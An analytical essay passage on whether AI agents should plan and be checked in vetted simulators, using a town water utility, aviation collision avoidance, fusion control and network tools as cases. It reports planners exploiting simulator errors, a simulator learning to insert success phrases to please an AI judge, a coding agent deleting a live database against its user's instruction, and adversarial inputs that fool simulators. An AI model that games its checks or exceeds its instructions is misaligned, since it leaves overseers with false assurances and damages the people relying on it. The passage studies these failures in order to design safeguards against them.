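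Being able to read the simulator helps because engineers can limit some of its errors by reasoning from physics instead of sampling. But they can do this only for what the equations describe, which doesn't include corrosion.

The theory assumes a finite number of states and an agent that can see which one it is in, but pressure varies continuously and the water agent sees only its gauges. The measure of error is also very strict. If EPANET predicts exactly 41.0 psi and the true pressure is 41.2, the prediction counts as completely wrong, so $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon is two hours. Engineers would have to group pressures into bands to get a useful number.

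The theorem also proves only that reversed pairs exist, not that they are large or that a planner will find them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues worked out two small exploitable examples with an effective horizon of 10 steps. The largest two-sided reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while their bound allowed for 8.79 and 8.52. A planner may therefore be safe well beyond $H$, and setting a town's planning horizon by the formula would be a mistake. The result is more useful as a warning that $H$ grows slowly as the simulator becomes more accurate.

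### Shorter plans

A simple response is to plan a short way ahead, act, and plan again from the new readings. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, checked whether a planner of this kind, looking 15 steps ahead, exploited errors in its simulator. The task was to swing a two-jointed pendulum upright, which is hard to predict because its motion is chaotic. Across three training runs with ten test episodes each, they found only small differences between predicted and actual scores. They think the short horizon and constant replanning are probably the reason. In other tests, longer horizons sometimes made performance worse, but a horizon can also be too short. An earlier planner that looked one step ahead did worse on three of four tasks than a policy that didn't plan at all.

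The old main shows a more serious problem. If the agent's effective horizon is shorter than about 3.8 hours, the simulator ranks the two schedules correctly. Hard pumping does score higher over so short a period, because the savings are immediate and the burst probably comes later. An agent that replanned every hour with this horizon would choose hard pumping every time, and the main would have a 97 percent chance of bursting within a week. This would not count as exploitation under the formal definition. The horizon has to be short enough for the simulator to be reliable and long enough to include the harm, and for slow damage such as corrosion there may be no such horizon.

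Replanning works best when the readings reveal an error before it does damage. If a tank drains faster than predicted, the agent has time to respond, but a corroded main may show no sign of weakness until it bursts.

### Pessimistic planning

Another response is to lower the score of any plan that relies on doubtful predictions. The planner then maximises

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \lambda\, u(\pi),$$

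where $u$ now measures how uncertain the model is about the plan and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. *RENEW* (2026) describes such pessimism as the typical response to exploitation. Some versions treat every uncertain step as a dead end with a bad score. The utility would be doing much the same if it refused all commands outside the range where crews had tested EPANET.

Developers often measure a learned model's uncertainty by training several networks and seeing how much they disagree. Spieler and Behnke tested how well this works on a simulated running dog. While their planner was in control, the rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and the actual error in predicted value was 0.46. Disagreement is therefore a useful but unreliable warning. If no main has ever burst in the utility's logs, the networks may all predict that hard pumping is safe.

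*RENEW* proposes repairing the model instead, by asking people for their preferences about its most uncertain predictions. People would easily spot a cube that sticks to a gripper without touching it, but they would be less help in judging predictions about a pipe that nobody has dug up. The method also wouldn't collect preferences about errors that the model made with confidence.

The planner can also prepare for the worst. Engineers write down a set $\mathcal{U}$ of models that might be true, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case score:

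$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} J_M(\pi).$$

The set $\mathcal{U}$ could contain one model in which the old main is sound and one in which it has a 2 percent chance of bursting each hour. The worst-case score is 9.90 for steady pumping and 8.71 for hard pumping, so the planner chooses the steady schedule without needing to know which model is right. If the real network behaves like one of the models in the set, the real score can't be lower than the worst-case score.

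Planning for the worst case across a set of models is the best answer that supporters of vetted models have to the theorem, and ARIA's original plan already included it. A safety guarantee needs only a simulator that never makes a dangerous policy look safe, and such a simulator can still rank thousands of pairs of harmless policies in the wrong order. The drawback, as with the toy tank, is that a wider set of models rules out more good schedules. The planner may also exploit anything that all the models leave out. If none of them includes bursts, a worst-case planner will choose hard pumping too.

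### A separate model for the audit

Suppose that, among the million schedules that would really give the hospital 18 psi, the agent has picked the one that looks best in the simulator, with a predicted pressure of 25.8 psi. If the utility checks that schedule in the same simulator, it will get 25.8 psi again. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state the general principle in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*. A model used to train a policy can't by itself certify that policy, because training has optimised the policy against the same errors that the audit must detect.

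A second simulator with independent errors would predict 18 psi on average and reject the schedule. But two EPANET models built by the same engineers wouldn't have independent errors, since both would leave out bursts and might show the same closed valve as open. The agent also shouldn't use the second simulator in its search. If it can see why its schedule failed and retry indefinitely, it will end up optimising against both simulators, so the utility should limit the number of attempts.

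Real trials are the most independent check, but they are slow to give conclusive results. Ariq and Ahmad's method uses a learned model to decide which policies to compare, but rejects a policy only on the basis of fresh real results. With 64 test episodes, the method certified its choice in 13 percent of cases for the running robot and in none for the walking one.

Restraining the search from the start may work better. Liu and colleagues trained a separate network on recorded movements to suggest plans, and used the world model only to choose among them. Picking the best of 100 suggestions gave a true error of 20.2, lower than the original planner reached at any of its 90 steps.

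These results favour CHECK over STRICT. Under STRICT, the simulator's predictions are least reliable for the plans the agent chooses, because the search has optimised those plans against it. Under CHECK, proposals can come from a source that hasn't optimised against the simulator, but that advantage disappears if the agent was trained in it. Under TEST, developers can easily make the similar mistake of training and evaluating an agent in the same simulator. *WaterAdmin* trained and evaluated its controller in EPANET, so a utility would need evidence from another source to certify it.

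## Where vetted models already govern automated action, and at what cost

In aviation, ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A computer works out the advice in advance, optimising it against a model that people wrote and examined, and engineers tested the system against other models. ACAS X is the closest system to STRICT in regular service, although pilots usually carry out the advice themselves. Fusion researchers have met the weaker TEST reading, and some operators of large computer networks follow CHECK.

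### Collision advice worked out in advance

Airliners have carried an older system, TCAS, for decades. It projects both aircraft's paths in straight lines and, if they will pass too close, chooses a climb or descent, assuming the pilot will respond after five seconds. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended too, following an air traffic controller's instructions. TCAS never reversed its advice to the second crew, and 71 people died. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces this weakness to a model that assumes pilots always follow TCAS's instructions.

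ACAS X replaces the fixed rules with probabilities and costs. A near collision has a very large cost, an instruction to the pilot has a small one, and reversing an instruction costs extra. The model gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that the aircraft will be in state $s'$ a moment after receiving advice $a$ in state $s$. The lowest average cost with $k$ steps left is then

$$V_k(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \Big],$$

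where $c(a)$ is the cost of the advice. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where it knows every cost, and works backwards one step at a time. This method is called dynamic programming.

In a toy version, two aircraft are at the same height, and a collision carries a penalty of 100. Without advice, the gap stays the same with probability 0.6 and shifts one level up or down, each with probability 0.2. An instruction to climb carries a penalty of 1 per step and raises the aircraft one level with probability 0.8, because pilots sometimes respond late. Descending works the same way in the other direction.

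| Steps left | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of climbing | Best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 21 | Climb |
| 2 | 13 | 6 | Climb |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3.2 | Climb |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | Wait |

With four steps left, the aircraft will probably drift apart anyway, and there is still time to act if they don't. The same delay in acting appeared in plots of a simplified version of ACAS X, and it surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years.

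The real problem may need 10 million states, but solving it took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer in 2012. The result is a table of about 300 megabytes. Every second, the onboard system estimates the positions of both aircraft and looks up the best advice in the table. Engineers can read the model that produced the table, but the table is too large to read entry by entry, so they examine it with plots and simulations.

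Dynamic programming searches its model exhaustively, so one would expect problems wherever the model leaves something out. This happened in the early tests with aircraft approaching parallel runways, which the model didn't explicitly include. ACAS X issued over a third more instructions than TCAS in that situation. The extra instructions were a nuisance, and too many false alarms can lead crews to switch the instructions off. Overall, the risk of a near collision in the same tests was about 46 percent lower with ACAS X than with TCAS.

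### How engineers checked the encounters

Engineers can't wait for enough near collisions to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system, so they simulate them. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes a generator of realistic encounters, built from 427,367 real ones recorded by 134 radar sites. The first American model, in the 1980s, used 1,683 encounters from 12 sites. The newer generator uses the data to estimate how likely an aircraft is to change its speed, turn or climb, given variables such as its altitude and the type of airspace. A plain table of all these probabilities would have hundreds of millions of entries. The researchers reduced this to thousands by working out which variables directly affect which others.

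A vetted simulator can be partly learned. Its variables have names, so an engineer can look up how often aircraft in the model level off at a given altitude and compare that with radar data.

The developers tuned ACAS X over six rounds and tested each version on the same set of encounters, so good results on those encounters became weaker evidence with each round. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) gives better evidence about ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, adapted the American encounter generator using more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data.

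Some of the pilots in those recordings had been following TCAS instructions, so EUROCONTROL removed the effect of those instructions on the flight paths. Otherwise the simulation would have tested the new system on encounters that the old one had already partly resolved. A water utility would have the same problem if it tested a new agent on logs that included the operators' corrections.

EUROCONTROL checked that the simulated encounters were realistic and statistically similar to real ones. Two outside organisations analysed samples with their own simulators. The main comparison then covered the equivalent of about 30 billion flight hours.

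| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Safety when pilots follow the advice | 16 to 24 percent better |
| Safety when one pilot doesn't | About 47 percent better |
| Instructions to pilots | About 60 percent fewer |
| Very close encounters that produce an instruction | 85 percent, against 97 percent |

The largest safety gain is in the situation that caused the Überlingen crash. In the encounters without instructions (last row), the aircraft converged very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety in the simulations. TCAS still did slightly better when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet.

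These figures depend on the encounter generator and a standard model of how pilots respond. Sybert Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre objects that sensor errors and differences between pilots have received only limited attention in such studies. EUROCONTROL's generator also derives from the American one, so the two could share mistakes. It didn't model future changes in air traffic, so EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring the system in service.

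Proofs have had a similar limitation. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer write in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) that earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X assumed that the other aircraft could manoeuvre only in very limited ways, so their guarantees might not hold if a pilot turned unexpectedly.

### What aviation paid for it

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing ACAS X in 2008. European law first allowed airliners to use ACAS Xa in place of TCAS from 10 March 2025, as FlightGlobal reported. The process took seventeen years, which is long for a system that chooses among a few vertical instructions. Much of that time went on international standards, new sensors and compatibility with TCAS, none of which a town's water utility would need.

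Even then, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decided against making airlines install it, so they can keep TCAS. The agency concluded in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024) that the benefits were mostly operational and that nobody had shown the overall improvement to be large enough to justify a mandate.

The rule doesn't seem to have reduced performance much, since ACAS X beats the hand-written rules it replaces on most measures. Nobody has flown a planner with a freely learned world model against it, which is the comparison that would matter most to critics of STRICT.

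The limits placed on these systems also reduce their coverage. Near the ground, collision avoidance systems stop telling pilots to climb or descend, because a wrong or distracting instruction could be dangerous there. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided about 300 feet above the Potomac River in Washington, and 67 people died. TCAS gives no such instructions at that height. A bill summarised by the House Transportation Committee (2026) would require the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa should give warnings and instructions at lower altitudes. Limiting an automated system to the range where people trust it protects them from its mistakes, but they need other protection outside that range.

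### Controlling a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Plasma that touches the wall cools and may damage the machine. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave and colleagues (2022), from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, trained a neural network to control the centre's tokamak. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

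A controller that has a tenth of a millisecond for each decision has no time to simulate several plans. The team therefore trained the network in a physics simulator, then ran it on the real machine without further training. The network held plasmas in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once.

The simulator calculated how the coils' magnetic fields would move and shape the plasma, but represented some of the plasma's internal behaviour only roughly. The team randomly varied the uncertain quantities during training, and used penalties and early stops to keep the network away from conditions the simulator modelled badly, much as a pessimistic planner avoids doubtful predictions.

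In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that the learned controllers still had significant drawbacks compared with traditional ones, such as small inaccuracies that persisted throughout an experiment. Changes to the training improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65 percent in simulation and made learning a new task at least three times as fast. Experiments on the Lausanne machine supported the simulated results.

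Later work also ran into the limits of the physics simulators. A "tearing" instability breaks up the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma, and it is hard to predict quickly enough from equations. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a predictor on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, and used it to train a controller. The controller steered real plasmas away from the instability. A strict ban on learned world models would have prevented this experiment.

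In October 2025, Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would use TORAX, a fast, open-source plasma simulator, to prepare for SPARC, a tokamak much more powerful than the one in Lausanne. A failed experiment in Lausanne usually wastes a few minutes, so the researchers could find the simulator's faults by trying the controller on the machine. Larger tokamaks store far more energy, and losing control of the plasma can damage them, so the simulator has to be right more often before anyone tries a controller on one.

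### Changing a computer network

A large computer network contains thousands of routers, each of which passes data along according to its own configuration file. A mistake in one file can cut off a data centre on another continent. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel et al., 2015) describes Batfish, a tool that reads all the files, calculates which route each router would choose, and checks whether data would still reach its destination. Batfish is a good example of CHECK because engineers can run it on a proposed change before any router receives the change.

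Alibaba built a similar system, Hoyan, for its worldwide network. Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage*, report that the main difficulty was that router makers interpret the same standards differently. For example, if an engineer forgets to attach a filter to a connection, one maker's router may accept every incoming route and another's may reject them all. A simulator that assumes the first behaviour will approve a change that disconnects the second router.

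Hoyan's first models of the routers contained on the order of ten such errors. The team found them by comparing the routes Hoyan predicted with those the live routers had chosen, then tracing each disagreement to the first device where it appeared. After they corrected the models, Hoyan's accuracy was close to 100 percent. Alibaba came to use Hoyan for all critical changes to this network, and the failure rate of updates fell by more than half in 2019.

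This works because engineers can compare the model's predictions with the live network, which takes little effort. Suppose 200 routers each hold 10,000 routes. Engineers can copy the routing tables overnight and check two million predictions by morning, whereas the utility's crews spent six nights opening hydrants to check 90. Many of the two million would be near-duplicates, but the quirks of each manufacturer's routers would appear repeatedly, and a fault would usually be easy to find.

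Inspecting the live routes can't reveal every fault, because some behaviour appears only when a cable fails or a router's software has a bug. The checking program can also fail. On 4 October 2021 a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and took its services offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, said an audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Under CHECK, people may propose riskier actions because they expect the check to catch them, so an operator has to test the checker on commands it should block.

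### Running a copy of the software

An agent that works in software, unlike one that runs pumps, can often test its actions on a copy of its environment instead of a model. Developers can duplicate a database or a whole computer, let the agent try its commands there, and then discard the copy. Because the copy runs the same program as the original, nobody has to validate a model's equations.

Agents that act without a vetted simulator can do serious damage. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it not to make changes. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

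Suppose the water utility asks an agent to correct 4,000 bills. The agent works on a copy of the billing database from midnight, and every bill comes out right. At nine in the morning, it runs the same commands on the live database. If 30 customers an hour have paid since midnight, 270 balances in the copy are out of date, and the agent may charge those people again. A clerk may also be editing one of the accounts when the commands run.

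Databases have a good remedy for this. The agent can attach a condition to each change, which works as a small run-time monitor by letting the change through only if the live balance still matches the one in the copy. The agent can also make all the changes inside a transaction on the live database, inspect the result, and cancel them before anyone else sees them.

Neither remedy covers what happens outside the database. The bank may offer its own test version of the payment service, but that version may accept a payment that the real service would refuse. Cancelling a database transaction won't recall 4,000 emails that have already gone out. The utility could hold the emails for an hour and let a person read a sample, which would reduce the damage but wouldn't make the copy any more accurate.

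### Agents that don't use the simulator

Even an exact simulator helps only if the agent uses it properly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models the option of simulating an action before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes around a warehouse puzzle. For these, the simulator was a clone of the environment, so its predictions were correct.

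Some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Within the GPT family, larger models used it less than smaller ones. When agents did simulate, they often misread the result or failed to compare alternatives. On the interactive tasks, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with access to the simulator than without it. Requiring models to simulate every action before taking it didn't reliably help either.

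An ordinary search program with the same clone could solve small puzzles of this kind by trying the moves in order, so the clone provided enough information. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may well use simulators better. But the result is a reason not to leave the use of the simulator to the agent. Under STRICT or CHECK, a separate program should run the simulator and apply the specification, as Hoyan does for network engineers who might forget to check.

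### When there is no copy to run

A learned simulator can imitate systems that an agent can't clone, such as a search engine or another company's website. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one from Alibaba, trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The simulator predicts the text that would come back, given an agent's action and the history so far. The team tested it and other language models on 2,170 examples with known responses. Another AI model scored each prediction against the real response for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

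| What the model had to predict | *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Results of programming tools | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| Output of a command-line terminal | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| Next state of a web page | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| Search results | 37.8 | 37.3 |

These are marks out of 100, so 57.7 is not the percentage of terminal predictions that were correct. Facts received the lowest marks of the five qualities. Stronger general models have come out since June 2026 and may do better.

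The marking was also lenient about files that existed before the agent started and that the simulator had never seen, accepting any plausible guess about their contents. That is fair, because no simulator could know what was in them, but it matters for CHECK. An agent about to delete a folder needs to know whether this particular computer has a backup, and a plausible but wrong guess could be disastrous.

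Training added a subtler bias. The simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions because the AI judge scored them higher. The team changed the scoring to discourage this. Still, a simulator rewarded for reporting success is a poor choice for deciding whether an action is safe, and its owners would have to test for that bias directly. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) found that hostile inputs can also make learned simulators predict harmless results for harmful actions.

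The same simulator was much more useful for training. The Qwen Team trained a small agent entirely on invented search results about invented facts, and its score on a real search benchmark rose from 34.0 to 50.3. Training the same starting model with a live search engine raised its score to 45.6. The invented results revealed less, so the agent learned to open pages and read them. In another experiment, the simulator had too little information about the tools it was imitating, and training in it lowered an agent's score slightly, from 32.4 to 31.5. A simulator can be valuable for training even if it gets wrong the details that a pre-action check would depend on.

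### What the working cases have in common

Each of the successful systems has a narrow task. ACAS X chooses a vertical instruction, the plasma controller sets coil voltages, and Hoyan computes where data will go. In each case, engineers could define failure without settling any large question about what people want.

These systems also operate in bounded environments. A router's configuration file contains most of what determines its routes, and a tokamak's vessel encloses the plasma. The sky is more open, but an encounter between aircraft lasts about a minute, and physics limits what an aircraft can do in that time. Performance fell when something outside these bounds mattered, such as an aircraft lining up with a parallel runway.

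The simulators were also easy to correct against the real world. Radar was already recording the aircraft, the Lausanne team could try again after a failed experiment, and the right answers were already on Alibaba's routers. Without those corrections, the simulators would have kept their initial errors.

Engineers adopted vetted models where good models were already within reach, so the record is strong evidence that the rule can work in such places but weak evidence about the open-ended work that many people want from AI agents. The main drawback of a universal rule would be the tasks it ruled out, which a tally of the systems that passed leaves out.

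The town's pumps are close to the favourable end, though their simulator is corrected against real outcomes less often than Hoyan is. CHECK looks practical there, particularly if the agent stays within tested conditions. If the utility also wanted the agent to persuade residents to save water during a drought, its simulator would need to predict how residents would respond.

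## When people and other agents are part of the environment

People are harder to simulate than pumps or aircraft, which obey the same physical laws whatever the agent is trying to do. People differ from one another, react to what the agent does, and change their habits once they understand how it makes decisions. Much of the work companies want from AI agents, such as selling, negotiating and advising, depends on those reactions. If the proposed rule works only where people hardly matter, it will exclude most of that work.

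*Combining price and non-price interventions for water conservation* (2024) describes field experiments covering 64,186 household-days of water use. When households began paying for each extra unit of water, those that had received no earlier encouragement to save cut their use by 8 percent on average, but 21 percent of households used more. A simulator fitted to the average could predict total use correctly and still get the direction of change wrong for a fifth of the households.

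### When the residents learn the tariff

Suppose the town lets the water agent set prices as well as run the pumps. The utility's logs include a few days when a pump failed and the operators raised the price by 20 percent without warning. Residents used 10 percent less water on those days. From these days, the agent's model predicts that a 20 percent surcharge every weekday evening will cut evening demand by 10 percent.

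It probably won't. On the emergency days, people put off their washing until the price came down. If every weekday evening is expensive, they have less reason to wait, and demand might fall by only 3 percent. Residents may also work out that the agent raises prices on hot days, when the tank runs low. They could then fill baths and water butts as soon as hot weather is forecast, so the surcharge would increase demand just as the tank was emptying.

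The economist Robert Lucas set out the general problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976. He was criticising models which implied that governments could get lasting reductions in unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Such models have the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ is the policy, $\varepsilon_t$ is chance, and $\theta$ describes how people behave. Economists estimated $\theta$ from past data, then simulated new policies with $\theta$ unchanged. Lucas objected that people choose their behaviour partly by what they expect the policy to be. If $\lambda$ stands for the rule that sets the policy, the model needs $\theta(\lambda)$ in place of $\theta$, and a new rule changes the behaviour that the model takes as fixed.

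A good forecasting record therefore doesn't show that a model can evaluate a new policy. The town's demand forecaster may have been accurate for years because prices followed the same pattern. Lucas also noted that forecasters keep adjusting their estimates as new data arrive, which helps them predict the next few months but not the effects of an untried policy.

His argument shows that behaviour can change, but not that the change will be large. He also thought people's responses might be predictable when a policy is a fixed rule that they know and understand. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence." For the utility, that means publishing a simple tariff and studying towns that have used a similar one for years. An agent that invents a new price every hour would be much harder to simulate, because residents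 could never form habits.

### Allowing for anything people might do

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest modelling people with nondeterminism instead, like the valve that a contractor may have left shut. The model lists what each person might do without assigning probabilities, and the agent must be safe for every combination of behaviours in the allowed set, $B$.

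This is a good answer to Lucas, because nobody has to know how a new tariff will change people's behaviour as long as the result stays inside $B$. But the agent may do less as $B$ gets wider.

Suppose the toy tank holds 800 cubic metres and must always hold at least 200. The agent wants to stop the pump for a whole number of hours so that a crew can repair it. The engineers assume that demand returns to at most 120 cubic metres an hour once the pump restarts.

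| Highest hourly demand in $B$ | What the set allows for | Longest permitted stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m³ | An ordinary evening | 6 hours |
| 120 m³ | The limit in the original proof | 5 hours |
| 200 m³ | The end of a televised match | 3 hours |
| 300 m³ | A rumour that the water is about to go off | 2 hours |
| 700 m³ | Garden hoses running all over town | None |

If the repair takes four hours, a utility that takes the match into account can't let the agent schedule it without finding another source of water.

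Ignoring probabilities makes the worst case very bad when many people are involved. Suppose the town has 4,000 homes that draw 25 litres an hour on average, or 100 cubic metres in total. If each home could draw up to 500 litres an hour, $B$ has to include an hour in which they all do, and demand reaches 2,000 cubic metres. Physical limits can shrink the set to a useful size. If the main into the town can carry only 300 cubic metres an hour, the engineers can use that figure whatever the residents do.

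Physical limits such as pipe capacity don't bound how people respond to a message. If the agent warns residents about a drought, some may save water and others may hoard it. If $B$ includes widespread hoarding, the agent may be unable to send any warning. If $B$ leaves hoarding out, the proof assumes it won't happen, and whether it will is what the utility most needed to know. Sending no warning must also pass the check, and in a drought it may fail.

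Using different models for different requirements can reduce this drawback. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a driverless car, the main system relies on probabilistic models of other road users, some of them learned from data. A backup system has fewer safety requirements and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The town could similarly use a wide $B$ to protect the hospital's supply and ordinary forecasts to keep the electricity bill down.

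### Language models as stand-ins for people

Ordinary forecasts need odds, and language models may be able to supply them. For Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, an AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model information about one person at a time and asked it to answer as that person would. These results are from an updated version of the study that used Claude Opus 5.5 on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

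| Source of the predicted answer | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

With all the information, the model's accuracy was 72.8 percent. That is about two-thirds of the way from the score for giving everyone the most common answer to the rate at which people repeated their own answers on a retest. Researchers often divide accuracy by the retest rate, which gives the model 92 percent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 percent on the same scale.

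The extra information didn't help the model predict choices in five economic games played for real money. Its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the sample average for everybody gave 0.28. The simulated players chose too rationally. These results matter more for the water agent than the survey results do, because a tariff works by changing how people spend their money.

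Results were weaker across a wider range of new questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested simulations of 1,784 people who had each answered more than 500 questions. Survey researchers call these simulations digital twins, though they aren't constantly updated, as engineers expect a digital twin to be. Across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.20. Accuracy, measured by how close the answers were on each scale, was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model that knew nothing about the person. Most tests used GPT-4.1, but the newer models tested did no better overall.

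The twins were not very good at predicting groups either. Their average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, which is roughly the error the utility could expect from asking ten randomly chosen residents.

The twins' answers also varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is dangerous in a safety check because the residents who cause trouble are often the unusual ones. In Park and colleagues' study, the best simulations that used only prompts had 87 percent of the real spread. If water use followed a bell curve and simulations of it had the same shortfall, only about one simulated household in 3,500 would exceed an amount that one real household in 740 exceeds. A utility that used simulated residents to choose $B$ would probably make the set too narrow.

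Realistic answers are also poor evidence that a simulation can predict the effect of an intervention. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment testing 11 ways to encourage action on climate change. Three small, older language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical models fitted to real data, but their errors in predicting the interventions' effects were twice as large. Across countries, the correlation between errors in predicting answers and errors in predicting effects was only 0.10.

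Li and Ji then chose the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention. This made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. The largest errors concerned what people did rather than what they believed. Belief in climate change and action on it correlated at only 0.11 in the human data, but at between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulations. A utility's simulator could therefore closely match last year's survey of residents and still be badly wrong about a new tariff, as Lucas would have expected.

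The best recent results come from asking a model to forecast the effect directly, without simulating anybody. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave language models the published plans of economics studies and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error for 862 effects in 21 papers was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect from the other papers. The model also gave a range for each effect that was meant to have an 80 percent chance of containing the result, and about 80 percent of the results fell within their ranges.

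Suppose homes in the town use 500 litres a day on average, with a standard deviation of 250. Vivalt's median error would then be about 13 litres, while an 8 percent reduction in use is 40 litres. Forecasts that accurate can distinguish a useful tariff from a useless one. But the average error was nearly twice the median, and a few papers accounted for much of it. The studies also tested interventions that researchers had selected, whereas an agent that wrote a million messages and sent the one with the highest forecast would favour messages whose effects the forecaster had overestimated.

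Future models will probably simulate people better, but not in every respect. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants, which improved the models' predictions for studies they hadn't seen. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were better at most social simulation tasks. Scale did not help models reproduce human risk aversion, and it helped less with predicting how a person's answers would change over the years.

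Forecasts of averages may soon be good enough for many decisions, but a safety specification can also protect individuals, as davidad's one-in-10,000 limit on harm does. A tariff could meet the town's water-saving target and still lead a home dialysis patient to use too little water, and a forecast of the average effect would not show this.

### When other AI agents arrive

The town's residents may soon have agents of their own. Suppose the utility offers cheap water from 11 p.m., and 1,000 homes install AI controllers for their garden sprinklers. When people watered by hand, some forgot about the discount and others went to bed early, but the controllers all start at 11. If each uses 100 litres in the first hour, they add 100 cubic metres to a normal late-night demand of 60. The total of 160 exceeds the limit of 120 in the tank's proof, and the pump can deliver only 150.

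The engineers validated their simulator on a town without controllers, so it no longer describes the system the agent is running, even though nothing in the pipes has changed and every controller is doing what its owner wants.

Lucas expected people to adapt slowly to most changes in policy, but software can adapt the same night. If the water agent cuts the price after an hour of low demand, the controllers may learn by trial and error to wait an hour and then all start together. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that other AI systems may deliberately try to defeat an agent's safety measures. The set $B$ would then have to include whatever a capable opponent might try, which is much harder to list than gardeners' habits.

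In other ways, software agents are easier to deal with than people. Their makers could give the utility a copy to run inside its simulator, although the utility would need a new copy after every update. The town could also require each controller to wait for a random time of up to four hours before starting. That would spread out the extra 100 cubic metres to roughly 25 an hour and keep total demand near 85. A device that limits the flow to each sprinkler would be more reliable, because it works even if the controller's maker ignores the rule.

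### How accurate is accurate enough?

Supporters of vetted models would let the agent take only actions that are safe for everything in $B$. It could probably run the pumps and set prices within a narrow band, but not conduct a persuasion campaign. Supporters of learned models can reply that habits change too often for any fixed set to stay right, so the model has to keep learning. Continued learning is a good way to improve forecasts, but the model learns how people respond to a new tariff only after they have started paying it.

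The third camp would try the tariff in one district first. A real trial is better evidence than any of the simulations above, but Lucas's argument applies to trials too. Residents who know that a surcharge will end in a month may put off their washing, while a permanent one might persuade them to buy a more efficient machine.

The utility could combine these approaches by using $B$ to rule out unsafe tariffs, a language model to choose among the rest, and a trial to check the choice. A bad forecast would then lose the utility money or goodwill, but the hospital would still have water.

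How accurate the predictions must be depends on the decision. An agent running the pumps doesn't need to predict what each resident will do, as long as a physical limit on demand leaves it enough useful actions.

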